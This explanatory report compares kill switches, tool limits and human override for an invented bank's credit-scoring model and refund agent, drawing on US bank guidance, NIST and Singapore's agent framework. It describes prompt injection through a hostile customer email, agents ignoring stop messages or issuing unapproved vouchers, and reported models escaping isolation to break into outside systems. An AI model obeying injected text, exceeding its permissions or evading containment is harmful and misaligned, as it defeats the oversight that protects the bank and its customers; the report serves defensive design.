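# Controls for AI agents and for predictive models: kill switches, tool limits and human override

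## How a predictive model differs from an agent, and what the three controls are

Controls are the technical limits and working procedures that organisations use to keep an AI system to its purpose and to let people step in when it goes wrong. Many of them date from when AI at work mostly meant predictive models, which are statistical or machine-learning models that turn input data into a score, class or forecast. Banks, for instance, built their checklists for such models around validation, an independent check that a model is sound and accurate enough for its purpose.

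Organisations now also use agents, which are systems in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from earlier generative systems by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

Discussions of how to control AI agents often return to the same three controls. A kill switch halts the system, tool scope limits what it can do, and a human override path lets a person approve, refuse, interrupt, correct or take over its actions. How each control works in practice depends on the archetype, meaning the type of AI system, classed by what it does and what it can change. The archetypes are the predictive model, the generative assistant (which writes text or makes images for a person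 to use), the single agent and the group of agents. This division is close to the one in *COSAiS Use Cases*, from the US standards agency NIST.

The worked example is an imaginary bank that runs two systems. One is a credit-scoring model for loan applications. The other is a refund agent that reads customer emails, looks up orders and issues refunds for the bank's online rewards shop. All figures about the two systems are invented.

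### The scoring model

When someone applies for a loan, the bank's software turns their answers on the form into a row of data: income, debts, missed payments, years at the same address. The model applies a formula, fitted to the records of past loans, and returns a score, say 640 out of 1,000. The model does nothing more. Separate software then follows a rule set by the bank, declining the loan if the score is below 600, approving it if the score is above 700, and sending anything in between to a loan officer. If the same row is entered again the next day, the model returns 640 again.

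A scoring model can do plenty of harm without acting. A bad formula could turn away thousands of sound applicants in a week, and where the decision rule runs automatically, nobody reviews each case before the letter goes out. Predictive models and agents can both be fast or slow, and both can run with or without a person in charge. They differ in how the next action is chosen. With a scoring model, people wrote down the possible actions in advance (approve, decline, refer), so a wrong score can only lead to the wrong choice from that short list.

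### The agent loop

A language model on its own is no more active than the scoring model. It takes in text and returns text. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* points out that it cannot open a file or run a command. The harness, which is the software around an agent's model, does that by carrying out the model's tool calls. It also passes the model information. A tool call is one request to use outside software, such as reading a file or issuing a refund. *How tool use works*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that a developer lists the available tools and the form each request must take, the model produces a request in that form, and ordinary program code runs it and returns the result.

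Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The harness first builds a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a tool call or a final message. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A final message ends the loop. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls before answering a single user message. Bolin notes that the closing message often just marks the end of the work, and the main output is the changes on the user's machine.

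For the invented refund agent, one run might go like this:

1. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness puts the email into the prompt, together with the bank's refund policy and a list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call: look up order 4417.
3. The harness signs in to the order database, fetches the record (one kettle, €40, delivered on Tuesday) and adds it to the prompt.
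4. The model returns another tool call: refund €40 to the card on the order.
5. The harness passes this to the payment system, and the money leaves the bank.
6. Further tool calls mark the order as refunded and send the customer a reply. A last message without a tool call ends the run.

In steps 3 and 5 the harness uses credentials, the passwords, keys or digital tokens that other software uses to identify the agent and grant it access. The payment system checks the token and pays the refund without seeing the reasoning behind it. According to Anthropic, the model receives only a tool's description and result, so the credential need not be in its prompt. This protection weakens when an agent has broad access to files or a command line. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, traces the mishandling of credentials to such loosely limited access.

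Nobody at the bank wrote the sequence from step 2 to step 6. Liu contrasts this with a workflow, in which a developer fixes the order of the steps and the model fills in some of them. With an agent, the developer fixes only the conditions under which the model's choices take effect, but those conditions can greatly affect performance. In an early demonstration that Liu cites, GPT-3.5's score on a set of coding problems rose from 48.1% to 95.1% when software ran the model in a loop. A bank that validated only the language model would therefore have examined just one component of the agent, and Liu advises evaluating the model and its harness together.

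The loop also gives attackers a way in. The customer's email ends up in the same prompt as the bank's own instructions, and nothing guarantees that the model will keep the two apart. A prompt injection is text hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent mistakes for an instruction. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an email in a user's inbox that tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. An attacker could likewise email the refund agent that the policy has changed and that order 4417 now qualifies for €4,000. An applicant can deceive the scoring model too, by inflating an income, but this only produces a wrong score, which goes to the same rule as any other score. It cannot make the model do a new kind of thing. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections and monitors traffic for them, but concedes that even together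 these defences are no guarantee.

### What each system can reach

| | Credit-scoring model (invented) | Refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | One row of data per application | Customer emails, order records and the refund policy |
| What it can change | Nothing directly; the bank's rule turns a score into a decision | Order records, card balances, what customers find in their inboxes |
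| How fast | Milliseconds per score; letters go out the next morning | About one refund every ten seconds, day and night |
| What the bank can undo | It can rescore an applicant and reopen the decision, though the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms | It can correct a record and ask for money back; it cannot unsend an email |

The overnight wait in the left-hand column gives the bank some hours before a wrong score affects anyone. The refund agent has no such delay unless somebody builds one in.

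### Tool scope, before the action

Tool scope is the set of tools, data, amounts and destinations that an agent can technically use. It takes effect before an action, because any request outside the scope fails. It is usually set by the rule of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access required for the task. Casper and colleagues want permissions to match the current task and change with it, rather than be decided only once at launch.

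The word "technically" in that definition excludes limits that exist only in the prompt. The bank can write into the prompt that refunds must never exceed €100, but the model may misapply that instruction and a hostile email may contradict it. If the payment tool itself rejects any amount above €100, and any card other than the one on the order, the limit holds whatever the model produces, so the €4,000 email fails even if the model acts on it.

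A cap on each refund would still allow a hundred wrongful refunds of €40, so the bank also needs a cap on the hourly total. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* lists this kind of limit on frequency and spending as a "Rate and Scope Limiter", separate from the kill switch and the human approval gate. A limit on one tool does not automatically apply to others. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex (a closed-off space in which commands run) covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

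The scoring model has no tools to limit. The nearest equivalents are the choice of data that goes into the row and the list of decisions for which the bank may use the score, so that a model for car loans is not used to price mortgages.

### Human override, around the action

The human override path lets a person approve, refuse, interrupt, correct or take over what a system does. For the scoring model, this is ordinary office procedure. A loan officer who knows that an applicant missed payments because of a hospital stay can set the score aside and record the reason. The officer is making one decision about one case and can take a night to think about it.

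A person can intervene before, during or after the refund agent's work. Before a refund, an approval gate can hold the agent until someone consents. During a run, an employee can interrupt and redirect it. Afterwards, the employee can correct the record or take over the correspondence with the customer. Anthropic describes a simple version for its own apps, in which users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". "Needs approval" is an approval gate, and "block" narrows the tool scope.

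Human review is difficult when an agent acts at high volume. At one refund every ten seconds, the agent would issue 8,640 a day, and checking each for one minute would take eighteen people a full working day. Casper and colleagues accept that people cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions, and recommend choosing which actions need a human decision based on their risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The bank might send refunds above €50 to a person and let the rest go through without review. To set that threshold, it has to decide which mistakes it can tolerate, a decision it did not have to make in this form with the scoring model.

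### The kill switch, after something has gone wrong

A kill switch lets an authorised person or monitor halt a running system without that system's cooperation. It takes the system out of service, whereas an override usually deals with one action or one run and leaves the system in service.

The bank switches off the scoring model by no longer sending it data. Loan officers then decide by hand, or an older model takes over. The queue grows and some decisions may get worse, but nothing is left running, and the bank has a list of the decisions it may want to reopen. Switching off the model is close to the simplest stop in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press and which is generally safe to use. Someone still has to press it, though. Perez recounts how, at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, riders walked past a man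 caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

The refund agent is harder to stop, and one reason is how the order reaches it. Typing "stop" into its conversation is an in-band stop, a message that the agent must read and obey. An out-of-band stop works outside the conversation, for example by shutting down the program or cancelling its credentials. This second kind is needed because a model will sometimes miss or misread a message, or follow an injected one instead. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* also recommends it, but for the stronger reason that an agent will ignore any stop command it can ignore. That claim is overstated, since Anthropic, for example, trains its models to pause and ask when they are unsure.

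Suppose the stop takes effect after the agent pays a refund but before it notes the payment in the order record. The customer has the money, but the database still shows a refund due. When the bank restarts the agent, it finds an open case and pays again. Liu warns of this sort of silent corruption, which happens when a step is interrupted and later retried. The remedy is to build tools that can repeat a request without repeating its effect. Here the payment tool would check whether order 4417 had already been refunded.

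Credentials can also keep working after the stop. Okta, which sells identity-management software, tells customers that a disabled agent can obtain no new tokens, but that its existing ones stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. This lengthens the stop delay, the time between an order to stop and the moment when no further action is possible. If the refund agent's program is still running and its token has an hour left, it can issue another 360 refunds, or €14,400 at €40 each, after someone has disabled it. Groups of agents are harder to stop. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* warns that "Killing the parent does not recall the children", so if an agent has passed sub-tasks and keys to others, they have to be stopped too.

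*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning to an earlier checkpoint and taking compensating actions, where available, for whatever has already taken effect. The bank can reverse a database entry by itself, but it may need the customer's help to recover a payment, and some customers will have spent the money.

The kill switch may also fail. If it reaches the agent over a network and the network goes down, the agent could keep running with nobody able to stop it. TechTarget suggests that an agent that loses contact with its kill switch should switch to a locked or limited mode. The strict version is to fail closed, which means refusing all requests when the control breaks down. The payment system would then refuse every refund, including those owed to customers, until the connection returned.

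Some evidence suggests that stops are missing for different reasons in different systems. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 kept for analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked someone with the legal or institutional authority to order it, while incidents with agents mostly lacked the technical means. The percentages deserve little weight, because the coding depends on language models' judgement and publicly known incidents are not a fair sample. But the two invented systems would lead one to expect this split, since anyone with the authority can take the scoring model out of use, whereas the refund agent needs a mechanism built beforehand.

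## Bank model-risk guidance: a checklist written for predictive models

The checklist that banks use for predictive models comes largely from US guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow when a bank bases decisions on a model's output. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance together in April 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017.

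*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on complex models that underestimated how far losses would move together under stress, and too few independent people challenged the results. SR 11-7 then served for fifteen years as the standard for developing, validating and overseeing models. It was called guidance, but the article notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule.

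### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The invented credit-scoring model fits the definition well, but the bank's rule of declining anyone below 600 probably would not meet it on its own.

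The guidance is not binding, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For anything outside the guidance, it refers banks to their own risk management and governance practices. The regulators therefore never claimed that a checklist for predictive models would work for agents. The problem arises if a bank that already has the checklist and a team trained to use it applies it to a new agent awaiting approval.

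The regulators also promised a request for information, a formal call for comments that creates no new rules. The OCC said in April that the request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report, still described it as planned. It does not appear to have been published since, so its questions remain unknown. The FDIC has published a different request about its examinations of banks' computer systems. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that this request mentions agentic AI and includes a question about how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments.

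Meanwhile the OCC has partly filled the gap by itself. On 4 November 2026 it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence, and it covers ordinary systems too. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI and imposes no new requirements on banks.

### The checklist applied to the credit-scoring model

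SR 26-2 has no numbered checklist, but its headings are easy to use as one. We assume that the invented bank follows this US guidance, although it keeps its accounts in euros. All the figures below are also invented.

The bank begins with an inventory of every model in development or use. The entry for the scoring model lists its owner, its purpose (consumer loans), its data sources and its known limits. If the marketing department wants to use the score to choose who receives credit-card offers, the entry shows that nobody has approved that use. The guidance recommends further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use. The inventory also helps the bank find weaknesses that models share. If three models take applicants' incomes from the same database, a fault there affects all three.

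Next, the validators examine conceptual soundness, or whether the design suits the job. They ask why the developers chose those inputs and whether the formula treats them sensibly. For example, more missed payments should lower the score, all else equal. If they raise it, the data or the formula is probably wrong. Where the theory is hard to examine directly, the guidance suggests alternatives such as comparing the model with another one.

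Data quality matters because the bank fitted the formula to old loans. The records need to be accurate, and the old borrowers need to resemble today's applicants. But the bank never learns how the people it declined would have repaid, so its records overrepresent borrowers who looked safe at the time.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's forecasts with what happened. If the model predicted that 20 of every 1,000 borrowers in a score band would default and 45 did, the bank would adjust or rebuild the formula. Before launch, developers can run a similar test on loans they held back when fitting the formula, preferably including some from a later period.

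Defaults can take months or years to appear, so a bank also needs earlier warnings. Ongoing monitoring often includes the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current mix of scores with the mix the bank expected. The guidance does not prescribe this index or any other. The formula is:

PSI = sum over all score bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

"Actual" and "expected" are the shares of applicants in a band, and ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a band's share grows and negative when it shrinks, so their product is positive either way and changes in different bands cannot cancel out.

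Suppose the bank divides scores into two bands and expects half of its applicants in each. This month it finds 60% in the upper band and 40% in the lower:

- Upper band: (0.60 − 0.50) × ln(0.60 / 0.50) = 0.10 × 0.182 = 0.018
- Lower band: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = −0.10 × −0.223 = 0.022
- PSI: 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

The customary alarm level is 0.1, so the bank would take no action. With these two bands, the split would have to reach about 66/34 to set off the alarm. Even then, the model might be fine, for instance if an advertising campaign had attracted wealthier applicants whom the model scores correctly. The index can also stay at zero while the model gets worse. If a recession made people with the same scores default more often, only outcomes analysis would detect the change.

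Independent challenge keeps developers from evaluating their own models. The Federal Reserve calls it "effective challenge" and wants reviewers to have expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. A lending manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans is badly placed to judge the model, as is a validator who can find a fault but cannot delay the launch.

The last item covers models from outside suppliers. The same principles apply if the bank buys its credit score from another company, even though it may never see the formula or the data behind it. The bank can ask the supplier about the design and test results, then run the score on its own past loans and compare the forecasts with the repayments.

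These checks suit the scoring model because its results are repeatable and the bank can eventually compare its forecasts with repayments.

### The same checklist applied to the refund agent

A bank could take the seven items and apply them to the refund agent with very mixed results.

| Checklist item | How well it fits | What the bank would need to check for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Transfers | Owner and purpose, plus each tool, credential and spending limit, and who can stop the agent |
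| Independent challenge | Transfers | The same independence, with security experts among the reviewers |
| Conceptual soundness | Needs rewriting | Whether the job needs an agent at all, and which limits the tools enforce |
| Outcomes analysis | Needs rewriting | Whole runs, including what changed in the order database and payment system |
| Vendor models | Needs rewriting | Which version of the language model is running, and what happens when the supplier changes it |
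| Data quality | Misses the main risk | Who can put text in front of the agent |
| Monitoring for drift | Misses the main risk | Rare and harmful actions, as they happen |

The inventory carries over to agents with little trouble. According to *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the framework suggests linking each use of AI to its owner, supplier, permissions, monitoring and fallback arrangements. It also suggests writing an agent's boundaries in terms that someone can test. For example, "may refund up to €100 to the card on the order" is testable because a tester can request €101 and check whether the agent refuses, while "handles complaints about orders" is too vague to test. Mayer Brown's own example is a customer service agent that may answer questions and book appointments but may not issue any refunds.

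The framework adds that a bank may treat an agent's action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This standard has no real equivalent for the scoring model. Suppose the refund agent finds a way to send an unhappy customer a €20 voucher, and the customer is delighted. An outcomes analysis based on customer satisfaction would count this as a success, even though the agent had no permission to issue vouchers.

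Outcomes analysis is also harder because the agent may handle the same email differently on two occasions, so a single successful run proves little. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the framework recognises this problem, as well as changes in behaviour caused by model updates, new prompts or suppliers' modifications. An employee who rewrites the refund policy in the prompt may therefore change what the agent does without changing the language model. The bank would have to repeat its tests after such an edit, which a yearly validation might miss.

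Data quality checks fail in a simpler way. The hostile email that claims order 4417 now qualifies for €4,000 is a prompt injection, but it may be complete, recent and correctly formatted, and so pass the usual checks.

A drift measure calculated across all refunds can miss a few very large ones. Suppose half of the agent's 8,640 daily refunds are normally below €30 and half above, the payment tool has no €100 cap, and an attacker obtains 20 extra refunds of €4,000 each. The bank loses €80,000, but the share in the upper band rises only from 50% to about 50.1%. The PSI is about 0.000005, which indicates almost perfect stability. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes monitoring that covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For the refund agent, an alert on any payment above €100 would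 be far more useful than the PSI.

### Tools, accumulating errors and hostile inputs

Even a much better validation of the language model would leave out most of what determines how much damage an agent can do. A bank might use the same model in two agents, one that drafts replies for employees to send and one that pays refunds. A validation report on the model would be identical for both, but an employee could fix the first agent's mistake with a minute of editing, while a mistake by the second would cost money. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, described a similar progression in June 2024, from AI that informs people's decisions to AI that assists them to AI that acts for them. The ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) quotes his warning that the consequences of weak controls "increase steeply" along that progression.

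The November framework ranks risk by consequences rather than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC considers a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions potentially riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Under the April definition, that agent would probably not count as a model, because it follows fixed rules. A bank that reviews only what counts as a model could therefore examine the drafting assistant closely and skip the agent that moves money.

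SR 26-2 does say that banks should consider a model's purpose and importance to the business, and that misuse can make a sound model risky. A validator could interpret "use" broadly to include an agent's tools, but would have to think of this unprompted, because the text never discusses credentials, access rights or how to halt a running system.

Unlike a single prediction, an agent's task can also involve many steps, each of which adds to the chance of a mistake. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of getting fifty steps right is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so nearly four in ten such tasks would contain at least one mistake.

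A scoring model that is right 99% of the time has the same chance of making at least one mistake across fifty applicants as the agent has across its fifty steps. But the model scores each applicant separately, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the others. The agent's steps all belong to one job, so if it looks up the wrong order early on, it may go on to refund the wrong amount, close the wrong case and write to the wrong customer.

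The refund agent's job is much shorter, with perhaps four tool calls. If each call succeeds 99% of the time, all four succeed about 96% of the time. At 8,640 refunds a day, about 340 runs would include a mistake.

The calculation is rough. An agent sees the result of each tool call and may correct an error, which would raise the success rate above 61%. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult cases, leaving more of the others free of errors. Better models weaken the argument further, since at 99.9% per step, all fifty steps would succeed about 95% of the time, although greater accuracy does not help a customer whose money has already gone to someone else.

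The case for separate tests is stronger when outsiders can steer the agent. Validation normally relies on future cases resembling the test cases, but an attacker looks for a case the testers missed. Suppose a hostile email has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the refund agent each time it is sent. If the testers try it 500 times, they have about a 61% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker who later sends it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Steptoe reports that the OCC's framework treats prompt injection as a distinct security concern, especially where an agent can carry out transactions. More testing helps, but it cannot replace the cap in the payment tool.

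### The objection: banks already manage these risks

Regulators can reasonably reply that model-risk guidance does not need to cover everything, because banks already manage operational risk, fraud, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. The April footnote relies on those existing practices. The OCC tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and CNA reported in June that regulators were using existing frameworks instead of writing new AI rules. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

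Much of this is persuasive for the refund agent, because the bank's staff can act without waiting for a new theory of AI. The security team knows how to restrict a credential, the fraud team knows how to cap payments, and the technology staff presumably have some practice in shutting down software.

Separate reviews for every type of system would also take time. BCG, a consultancy, complains that risk, legal, security, engineering and business teams often review the same AI proposal and reach different conclusions. Some employees then give up, and others use AI without permission. BCG proposes a single online form that sends each request to one of four tiers. It thinks at least 75% of requests could proceed within hours under standard safeguards, and up to 20% within days if the company has handled something similar before. Experts would examine another 5% to 15% in depth, and the company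 would prohibit the remaining uses. BCG offers no data for these shares, so they are best treated as guesses.

There is better evidence that banks over-apply guidance. In 2023, US regulators issued guidance on managing outside suppliers, which they have since proposed to replace. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the regulators found that banks often applied it too broadly, and that some treated its examples as requirements and imposed heavier oversight on every supplier. A bank with a new control list for each type of AI system could easily end up completing every list for every system.

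The objection is a good argument against separate departments and repeated paperwork, but a much weaker one for applying the same tests to every system. BCG criticises one-size-fits-all reviews as well as duplicate ones, and its single form leads to very different amounts of scrutiny. One example it gives of a prohibited use is an agent that uses a newly adopted model and outside data and can start transactions without human approval. The refund agent is uncomfortably close to this. The OCC takes a similar approach within its existing risk categories. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists boundaries on permitted use, kill switches and defences against prompt injection among the framework's notable themes.

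General risk management can also leave a gap between teams. The validators might approve the language model while the security team approves its credential. Both teams have done their jobs properly, but nobody has checked what the model might do with that credential after reading a hostile email. A single inventory and application form, followed by tests for each type of system, would remove most of the duplication and close this gap. NIST and Singapore have begun to write controls by system type.

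However, the strictness of those controls should depend on more than whether a system is an agent or a predictive model. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples place real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and agent-initiated customer messages in the second highest. An agent that can only send routine emails may deserve less attention than a scoring model that decides who gets a loan.

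### What US banks changed in late 2026

Regulators increasingly asked banks about agents during 2026. In June, examiners were asking whether banks had controls such as kill switches. By October, all three regulators wanted to know how banks limit agents, track their decisions and shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which drew on Reuters reporting.

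The pressure had grown after cybersecurity tests in July, when OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, an AI company. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November, reports that several large and mid-sized banks afterwards set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

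Most of the changes Reuters describes narrow the agents' tool scope. Banks are giving agents fewer credentials, restricting which systems they can reach and separating test environments from everyday operations. They are also keeping passwords and activity records where agents cannot access them, so an agent cannot alter the evidence of what it did. Some banks now limit how long an agent can run and how much work it can do. These limits would reduce the number of actions that follow from the first mistake in a long task, but they would not prevent the mistake itself.

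Banks are also reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it had started. They are studying how to detect an agent that begins using an employee's credentials. A credential check alone would miss this because the login to the payment system would be valid.

The Reuters report is evidence of the direction banks are taking, but it reveals little about how far they have gone. It relies mainly on unnamed sources, attributes several details to a single source, and does not identify which banks made which internal changes. Some of the controls existed before July. Reuters also reports that no bank had suffered a similar incident, so there is no record yet of how the new limits perform in a real emergency.

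The banks' treatment of outside agents is better documented. In October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab confirmed that they block agents from logging in to customers' accounts with the customers' own passwords. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that Wells Fargo instead changed its terms so that customers bear the risk of whatever their agents do. Blocking makes sense for security, because an agent with a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank's systems, so the bank cannot give it narrower permissions. Banks also have a commercial motive, because an agent might move idle cash to accounts elsewhere that pay more interest.

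Shutting down a bank's own agent can interrupt work that customers depend on. One of Reuters' sources said that banks are therefore testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. The invented bank's loan officers can take over from its scoring model, but replacing the refund agent would require enough trained staff to handle 8,640 refunds a day. Otherwise, customers would have to wait for their refunds.

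## NIST and Singapore: controls written for each type of system

US bank regulators left each bank to manage the risks of agents itself, but two public bodies outside banking have begun to write controls for particular types of AI system. NIST is adapting its general security catalogue to each type in turn. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has a separate framework for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). NIST's draft text so far covers only predictive models, so a bank will find more advice on agents in Singapore's framework.

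### How a NIST overlay works

The catalogue, SP 800-53, contains security and privacy controls for almost any kind of computer system. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege. Organisations usually start from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact. An overlay then adjusts the controls for one use. According to NIST, overlay writers can select and modify controls, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open.

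For example, the catalogue's control on scanning for security weaknesses (RA-05) lets each organisation decide how often to scan. In its draft text for predictive models, NIST suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or the pipeline that feeds it, and at intervals based on a risk assessment. NIST also reminds organisations to include machine-learning libraries, which their usual scanning tools may not cover. The overlays are voluntary, but a security team that already uses SP 800-53 could follow this guidance without learning a new framework.

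NIST announced the project in August 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. It covers five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST gives credit underwriting as an example of predictive AI, so the invented bank's scoring model clearly belongs there. The plan is to publish five reports in this order:

- NISTIR 8605: overview and method
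- NISTIR 8605A: using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- NISTIR 8605B: adapting and using generative AI
- NISTIR 8605C: security controls for AI developers
- NISTIR 8605D: single agents and groups of agents

NIST does not appear to have published any of these overlays yet, even as a draft. It first hoped to release a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and later planned to release the first two reports by the third quarter, which ended in June. In early December 2026, the newest text on NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was still a January outline of the predictive overlay. The main change since January has been the project's name, which became COSIS in October to match the government's new term, "super intelligence".

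NIST intends to finish all the reports in 2027 if it has the resources. The report on agents comes last, so a bank that already has an agent awaiting approval may not get the guidance in time.

### Four controls compared

In the January outline, NIST (2026) gives detailed text for eleven controls and lists another 48 by name only. The outline uses two examples, predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants. Screening applicants resembles credit scoring because outsiders supply the data and the organisation updates the model when it learns how its choices turned out. NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, so a control missing from the outline may still apply.

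There is no agent overlay to compare with this outline. For the four controls below, the agent side therefore comes mainly from Singapore.

NIST's text on least privilege for predictive AI mostly covers who and what can access the model. It recommends separate identities for the software that trains, runs and monitors the model, each with access only to specific data and computing resources. With the refund agent, the bank also has to control what the model can access. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, an employee who may refund up to €200 could not set up an agent that refunds €500.

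The NIST outline gives only a title for its logging control. Its related text on monitoring is more detailed and covers attempts to corrupt a model, trick it into a wrong result or extract information about it. For the scoring model, the bank would want to keep the applicant's data, the version of the formula and the score. For an agent, IMDA wants organisations to trace every step, record whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user, and prevent anyone from deleting the records. IMDA says useful signals are hard to find in so many entries and suggests starting with high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to databases. It cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the refund agent's log should show what the payment tool did as well as what the model wrote about it.

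Both bodies warn that small changes to a system's configuration can have large effects. NIST's examples for predictive AI include changes to software libraries, model designs and data pipelines. IMDA wants organisations to define what triggers a review, including model updates, modified tools and changes in the business. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as prompt refinements, and a full one for model updates or adjustments to an agent's autonomy. A lighter review is reasonable for a prompt edit that makes the refund agent more polite, but not for one that changes the refund policy. The bank would do better to base the level of review on what a change could do, whichever component it touches.

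Incident response is the least developed part of the comparison. The outline selects no control from the catalogue's incident-response family, although it says unusual activity should lead to notifications and a response. NIST has only begun work on incident response for agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to adapt its general guide and write new guidance on incidents with autonomous agents. In October, NIST and two security agencies published ten practices. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include least privilege, strict lists of permitted network connections and ways to terminate an agent. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so they do not replace the missing overlay for agents in everyday use.

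IMDA advises deployers to match their response to the severity of an incident. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may require a halt until a person has reviewed it, and a catastrophic failure may require termination and a fallback. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide which alerts belong in which group.

### Singapore's limits on an agent's powers

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), announced the framework on 22 January. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after hearing from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The framework is guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. It has four dimensions: assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls and processes, and enable end-user responsibility.

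The first dimension begins with whether an agent suits the job, and IMDA points out that a fixed workflow may serve some purposes better. IMDA lists factors that affect how bad a failure would be, such as access to sensitive data, permission to change records and whether an action is reversible. It separates these from factors that affect how likely a failure is, such as the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside material. The refund agent is risky on both counts because it pays out money and reads emails from strangers.

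If the bank still wants an agent, IMDA advises it to limit three things before launch:

- which tools and data the agent can use
- how freely it can plan its work
- how far the damage can spread, including a way to take the agent offline

For the second limit, the bank could prescribe a procedure in which the refund agent looks up the order, checks the delivery date, checks for an earlier refund and only then pays. IMDA considers it more reliable to build such a sequence into the software than to describe it in a prompt. But as the bank fixes more of the steps, the agent becomes more like an ordinary workflow and loses the flexibility to deal with an unusual complaint.

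IMDA's case study of Dayos, a business software company, shows how an organisation can set these limits action by action. Dayos uses an agent to handle requests to its own IT department. Before launch, it scored every type of request on how severe a mistake could be, whether the company could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handled about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it could find the problem and propose a solution, but an engineer had to approve it. The agent was not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which included security changes.

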